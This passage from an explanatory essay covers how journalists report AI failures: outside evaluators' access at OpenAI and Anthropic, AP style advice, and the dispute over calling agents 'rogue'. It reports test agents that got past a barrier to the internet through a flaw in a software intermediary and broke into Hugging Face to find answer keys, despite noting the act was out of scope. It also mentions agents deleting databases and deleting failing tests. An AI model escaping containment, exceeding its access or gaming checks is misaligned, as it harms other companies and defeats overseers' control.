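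When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Redactions need not be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was withheld except where it says so.

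OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions, though Transluce may tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

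Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most important restriction for news coverage, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Reporters will not get the complete findings, which will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from unverified rumours, but it also makes it harder to report what managers knew before a failure, which is usually the hardest part of a case against a company. If OpenAI refuses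 to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the whole idea in September, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the hardest to answer, since a bank can't revoke its regulator's authority. But a reporter only needs an evaluator to have seen the records and be free to describe them, even if it has no power over the company.

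Money could compromise that freedom. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

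Evaluators will also be slower than the news. OpenAI's post on the Hugging Face break-in led to "rogue" headlines the same day, while Apollo's team will work for four months. Unless evaluators can comment as soon as an incident becomes public, reporters will still base the first day's story on the company's account.

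## The dispute over how journalists should describe AI behaviour

Even when reporters have only the company's account of a failure, they choose the verbs they use to describe it. On 23 September 2026, the day Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare break-in, the editors of the Associated Press Stylebook advised journalists on which verbs to avoid. Many American newsrooms follow the Stylebook, the news agency's guide to usage. "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," the editors wrote on X, so journalists should not give them human characteristics. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Associated Press (AP) wanted journalists to explain instead what a system does, how well it does it, "who built it", and whom it might affect.

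The AP published its first Stylebook chapter on AI in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that the AP warned journalists against giving AI human characteristics or using gendered pronouns for it, and reminded them that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. In May 2026 the AP added an entry on "AI agent". Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the AP describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and tells writers to explain what the agent is used for.

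The AP therefore accepts that an AI system can act, so it allows at least some wording that presents AI as an agent, and it objects mainly to wording that implies a mind. But in its September post, the AP also told journalists not to ascribe human "behaviors" to machines, and a strict editor could count hacking as one. The AP's own headline in July described OpenAI's models as "going rogue".

For failure stories, the advice to report "who built it" is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover who ran the system, what they asked it to do or what they let it access. A report on the PocketOS deletion could name Cursor and Anthropic, as the AP recommends, and still omit the token that let the agent delete the data.

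### Bender and Inie's replacements

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, propose a more detailed method in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026). They sort wording that makes AI sound human into six kinds, and ask writers to notice it, find an alternative and practise until the alternative becomes a habit. The alternative should describe what people build or use the system to do, make people the actors and avoid comparisons with thinking.

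| Kind of wording | Example | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | hallucination | undesirable output |
| Thinking | goal | success condition |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles to do something | None, because they see no accurate way to describe a computer's emotions |
| Communication | chatbot | conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Agency | AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
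| Human role | tutor, co-creator | Wording that presents the system as a tool or product |
| Names and pronouns | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |

They admit that some of these replacements are clunky, but think the extra effort makes people consider what the technology does. Their replacement for "AI agent" is partly a joke about its unattractive acronym, and they invite better suggestions.

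The term "success condition" improves some stories. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests has met its success condition, and the phrase prompts readers to ask who set such a poor one. Bender and Inie also recommend naming the particular product instead of writing "AI". Bender explains in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" covers chess programs, machine translation and software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Naming the product also identifies a maker whom a reporter can call.

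"Undesirable output" is a worse term than "hallucination" because it could mean an insult, a badly formatted table or an invented court case. There are good objections to "hallucination" too. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) quotes a request made in August that described the verb as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". "False statement" avoids the metaphor and makes clear what went wrong.

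Bender and Inie's advice on agency causes the most trouble. "The students used ChatGPT" is fine, because the students wanted an essay and ChatGPT produced one. The same change in the hospital agent's case gives "A charity used software to take waiting times from behind a hospital's login", which makes it seem that the charity planned a break-in, though nobody there asked for one. Their other option, a less agentive verb, might produce "Waiting times were copied from a restricted page", which doesn't say who or what copied them. Their method works well when a system does what its user wants, but in cases of misalignment it doesn't do that.

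### Why critics reject "rogue"

Many supporters of rules like the AP's think human-like wording lets companies avoid responsibility. In the Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli of Columbia University's journalism school quotes her own earlier argument that companies that humanise their products remove "the accountability for and acknowledgment of the flaws" that people designed into them. Bender and Inie make the same case in an earlier op-ed. The summary in its Turkish translation, bianet's *"Yapay zeka"dan nasıl bahsettiğimiz hakkında konuşmamız gerekiyor* (2026), adds that such wording oversells systems that are likely to disappoint.

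Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, goes further and accuses Anthropic of wanting this result. Anthropic holds that its models may deserve moral consideration. Bryson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, takes this as an attempt to make something that will be "theirs but not their responsibility". She offers no evidence of this motive, and giving the models moral consideration wouldn't by itself remove the company's responsibility, just as a farmer whose dog deserves moral consideration still pays for the sheep it kills.

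Navaroli's main example is a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a room number and a surname. She writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, because the child was just very motivated and had "good pattern-recognition skills". The comparison makes the dramatic vocabulary look silly, and it often is. But it is an odd argument against wording that attributes a mind to AI, because a child does think and want things. The example also suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility between the child who got in and the hotel that chose a bad password.

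Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher at the University of Cambridge, relies more on the facts of the Hugging Face break-in. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), he argues that OpenAI switched off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks and left them a route to the internet through Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for models that could not go online themselves. He also explains that "1,200 agents" means the same model running 1,200 times, not 1,200 different systems, which would help readers who imagine many independent machines making the same decision. About 95 per cent of the agents involved came from OpenAI's unreleased model.

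But he slightly overstates each of his three points. Some agents refused to take part, so OpenAI had not removed everything that might hold them back. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution. And a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory is different from an open door. Salvaggio is right that OpenAI created the conditions for the break-in, but he makes the outcome sound more inevitable than it was.

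*Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience* (Trent, 2026) has a similar problem. Trent compares an agent to a satellite navigation system that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a park. The comparison explains well how a system can follow an instruction and still defeat its purpose. But Trent also writes that the AI does exactly what it "was told to do, or what it was allowed to do", which doesn't describe an agent that gets round a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. The title also replaces one kind of anthropomorphism with another, because obedience is a human trait.

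Other critics worry more about exaggeration than blame. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warned journalists in November that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can overstate the threat. Some critics who reject the word "rogue" still take the incidents seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but its headline adds that researchers are increasingly concerned and want a slowdown. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, says directly beneath the title that the systems "still pose risks". Salvaggio is more sceptical of the larger fears. In November he was a guest on the Tech Won't Save Us podcast for *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI* (2026), an episode about how the story of an all-powerful AI distracts from harms that generative AI already causes.

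Leif Weatherby of New York University is harder to classify. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, his book *Language Machines* argues that language models have no minds or intentions yet produce meaningful language, so meaningful language does not require a mind. He sees no point in arguing over whether AI is human-like. A reporter who agreed with him would not treat a chatbot's apology as remorse, but would also have no reason to dismiss as meaningless the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another, from which investigators learned a great deal.

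### Replies from people at AI companies

The AP's post angered many people who work on AI. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes three of them, all of whom work for companies that sell AI systems. Their employers have an interest in AI sounding impressive, but their arguments differ and deserve separate answers.

Alan Rozenshtein, of Anthropic, doubted that a "style book should be making such confident metaphysical pronouncements". He has a point about the AP's first sentence, because philosophers disagree about what understanding is and an editor can't settle the question in a post on X. But the AP's practical advice doesn't depend on that sentence. An editor who is unsure whether a system can want anything has good reason to keep "wanted" out of a news report, just as a court reporter waits for the verdict before writing that a defendant meant to kill someone.

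Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that "AIs *clearly* think and understand" and that any definition of thinking that excludes systems able to solve Millennium Problems must be wrong. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Ball was referring to a solution credited to OpenAI's models, a claim that Landymore describes as controversial. If "think" means doing work that would take a person a lot of thought, Ball is right, and the AP's flat denial will confuse readers who have watched a chatbot work through their tax return. But he defended only "think" and "understand", two of the AP's four verbs. A proof is evidence that a system can reason, but it is little evidence about whether the system feels anything. Stories about failures mostly make mistakes about feelings and motives, as when they report that an agent "panicked".

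Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied that people "routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", and that a style guide should distinguish between using a word and believing it literally applies. Someone who says that the car doesn't want to start isn't claiming that the car has desires. Shevlin's own example was an AP film review in which Optimus Prime, a robot from the *Transformers* films, mourns and loves. That example is weaker because the reviewer is describing a story in which the character does mourn.

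Readers know that a car has no wants, so they don't take human-like wording about it literally. Many people are unsure about AI, though, and some firmly believe that their chatbot cares about them, so a newspaper can't count on every reader to take such wording as a metaphor. However, experiments so far have found that human-like wording in ordinary articles has little immediate effect, so the AP may be guarding against a fairly small danger.

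### The intentional stance

Shevlin's argument depends on some way to tell useful mental words from misleading ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett provided one in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which describes three ways to predict what something will do. One can take the physical stance and work from its materials and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance and assume that it will work as its designer planned, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best gets it what it wants.

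Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the electric currents and probably hasn't read the program, but can predict that the computer won't give away its queen for nothing, because it "wants" to win and "knows" that losing the queen would make that harder. In Dennett's view, those words are justified if they reliably predict what the machine does, even if nobody has found a wish in its circuits.

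A reporter could help readers predict the hospital agent's behaviour by writing that it was trying to complete its table of waiting times. Readers could then infer that it will only break in where the figures are restricted. Writing that the agent turned against its makers also describes a goal, but it would wrongly lead readers to expect sabotage.

"Panicked" fails the same test. If the Replit agent had panicked when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database, one might expect a calmer agent with the same access to leave the data alone, but nobody had evidence for that. "Rogue" fails when readers take it to mean betrayal, but does better in Marius Hobbhahn's sense, which implies no malice.

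Dennett's test is limited because a word that predicts behaviour well does not show that the system feels anything or deserves blame. Nobody thinks a chess computer is morally at fault for taking a bishop. Dennett himself was alarmed by software that people mistake for a person. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called such systems "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw them. The design stance is also better for explaining what a company should fix. Saying that the agent was trying to finish its table helps readers predict what it may do next, but an engineer fixing the problem would start from the fact that its training rewarded persistence.

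### The agent did it and the company is responsible

The accountability argument depends on the assumption that agency is a fixed quantity, so that attributing more to the system leaves less for the company. Responsibility doesn't ordinarily work that way. When a delivery driver runs a red light, the driver did it, and the employer may still have to pay. Cal Newport, who rejects the word "rogue", compares running these agents to strapping a weed cutter to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, he writes, the mistake was to attach something dangerous to an unpredictable animal. Newport blames the owner entirely but still describes the dog as jumping and doing the damage, and making the owner the subject of those verbs would misdescribe what happened.

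The same thing happens with companies. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" makes the company the subject, as critics would like, but most readers would take it to mean that somebody at OpenAI decided to do it. "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face" still names the company but allows for the fact that nobody gave the order. That fact weakens any claim that OpenAI meant harm, but strengthens the claim that it had lost control of something dangerous. It is also a warning to other companies that sensible instructions may not be enough. Andrew Ferguson's comparison of agents with tools has the same problem.

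Higgins denies that there is any agency to report, writing that AI cannot "take independent actions". This is true if "independent" means free of human causes, because people built and trained the agents and set their task, but by that definition a guard dog cannot act independently either. The agents did act independently in the sense that matters to a news reader, because they found a flaw that no human had told them about and used it for a purpose that no human had chosen.

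Even critics of agentive wording seem to find it hard to avoid. In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face agents as three successive "secret AI civilizations". Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this "dangerously misleading". Yet Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". In Salvaggio's essay, the model "finds an exploit" and the agents pass notes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told PBS that we lack an "everyday vocabulary" for describing agents without slipping into human terms. He then blamed OpenAI for ignoring warning signs and failing to watch what its agents were doing.

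Plain mechanical wording can also be wrong. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport answered Patel by describing a swarm of agents as a "prompt management strategy", in which a program splits a job into steps and sends each to a language model separately. This may have led readers to picture tidy office software, rather than the society with a history that Patel's readers may have pictured. On 1 September Newport had to add a correction because his account, which described how popular coding tools work, gave a false impression of what OpenAI had been running.

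A strict rule could suppress evidence. METR found that one agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" before adding "task impossible, peers doing it" and continuing. Salvaggio reproduces the note. A reporter can use it without claiming that the agent felt guilty, by reporting what the agent wrote and what it did next. Readers will then learn that the agent's text identified the boundary before the agent crossed it, which matters when judging whether clearer instructions would have helped.

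### Rewriting a "rogue" paragraph

The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) opened with the Hugging Face break-in on 7 August. It described a "gang" of AI agents that had escaped the lab and broken into one of the biggest online libraries to steal an answer key. The paragraph explained that OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses and that they were supposed to stay off the internet, then said "they went rogue and cheated". The article went on to ask for stronger federal oversight, so its writer used the word "rogue" and still wanted more control over the companies.

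A better paragraph would tell readers what task the agents had, what they were allowed to reach, what they did, whether anyone foresaw it, who could have prevented it and what is still unknown. With the facts public by the autumn, it might read:

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had told the agents to solve a set of hacking exercises and had made them less likely to refuse. They could request software through an intermediary program but were not supposed to reach the open internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises. Nobody is known to have told them to attack another company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received warnings of an incident like this, though it is unclear whether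 anyone predicted this route or target. OpenAI estimates that a monitoring system it had not switched on would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

The agents are still the subject of "broke into" and "found", because they did those things. Their notes support the purpose given in "to look for the answers". The revised wording drops "rogue" and also "gang", which suggests criminals who chose one another's company. Dropping "cheated" is harder to justify because the agents' notes offer some support for it, but "to look for the answers" describes what the cheating consisted of.

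A reporter could not have written all of this on 7 August, because OpenAI did not publish the estimate about monitoring until 26 August. An earlier version would have had to say that the public did not yet know how closely anyone had been watching the agents. Saying so would have been useful, because it would have shown what to ask OpenAI next.

The rewrite is much longer than the original paragraph and too long for a headline. An editor could fit either "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without orders" or "OpenAI cut safeguards before its agents hacked Hugging Face". They are equally accurate, but the second is much harsher on the company. The AP's rule and Bender and Inie's list don't help the editor choose, because neither headline says that the agents thought or felt anything.

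Editors can use the same questions to catch exaggerations that have little to do with human-like wording. On 8 August, TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* began by saying it seemed that "every frontier model" had broken free and launched a "devastating attack" on another company. Deleting "rogue" and "broken free" would still have left readers with a false impression. An editor could have corrected it by asking which models and companies were involved and how much damage was done, because Hugging Face had reported a much more limited intrusion.
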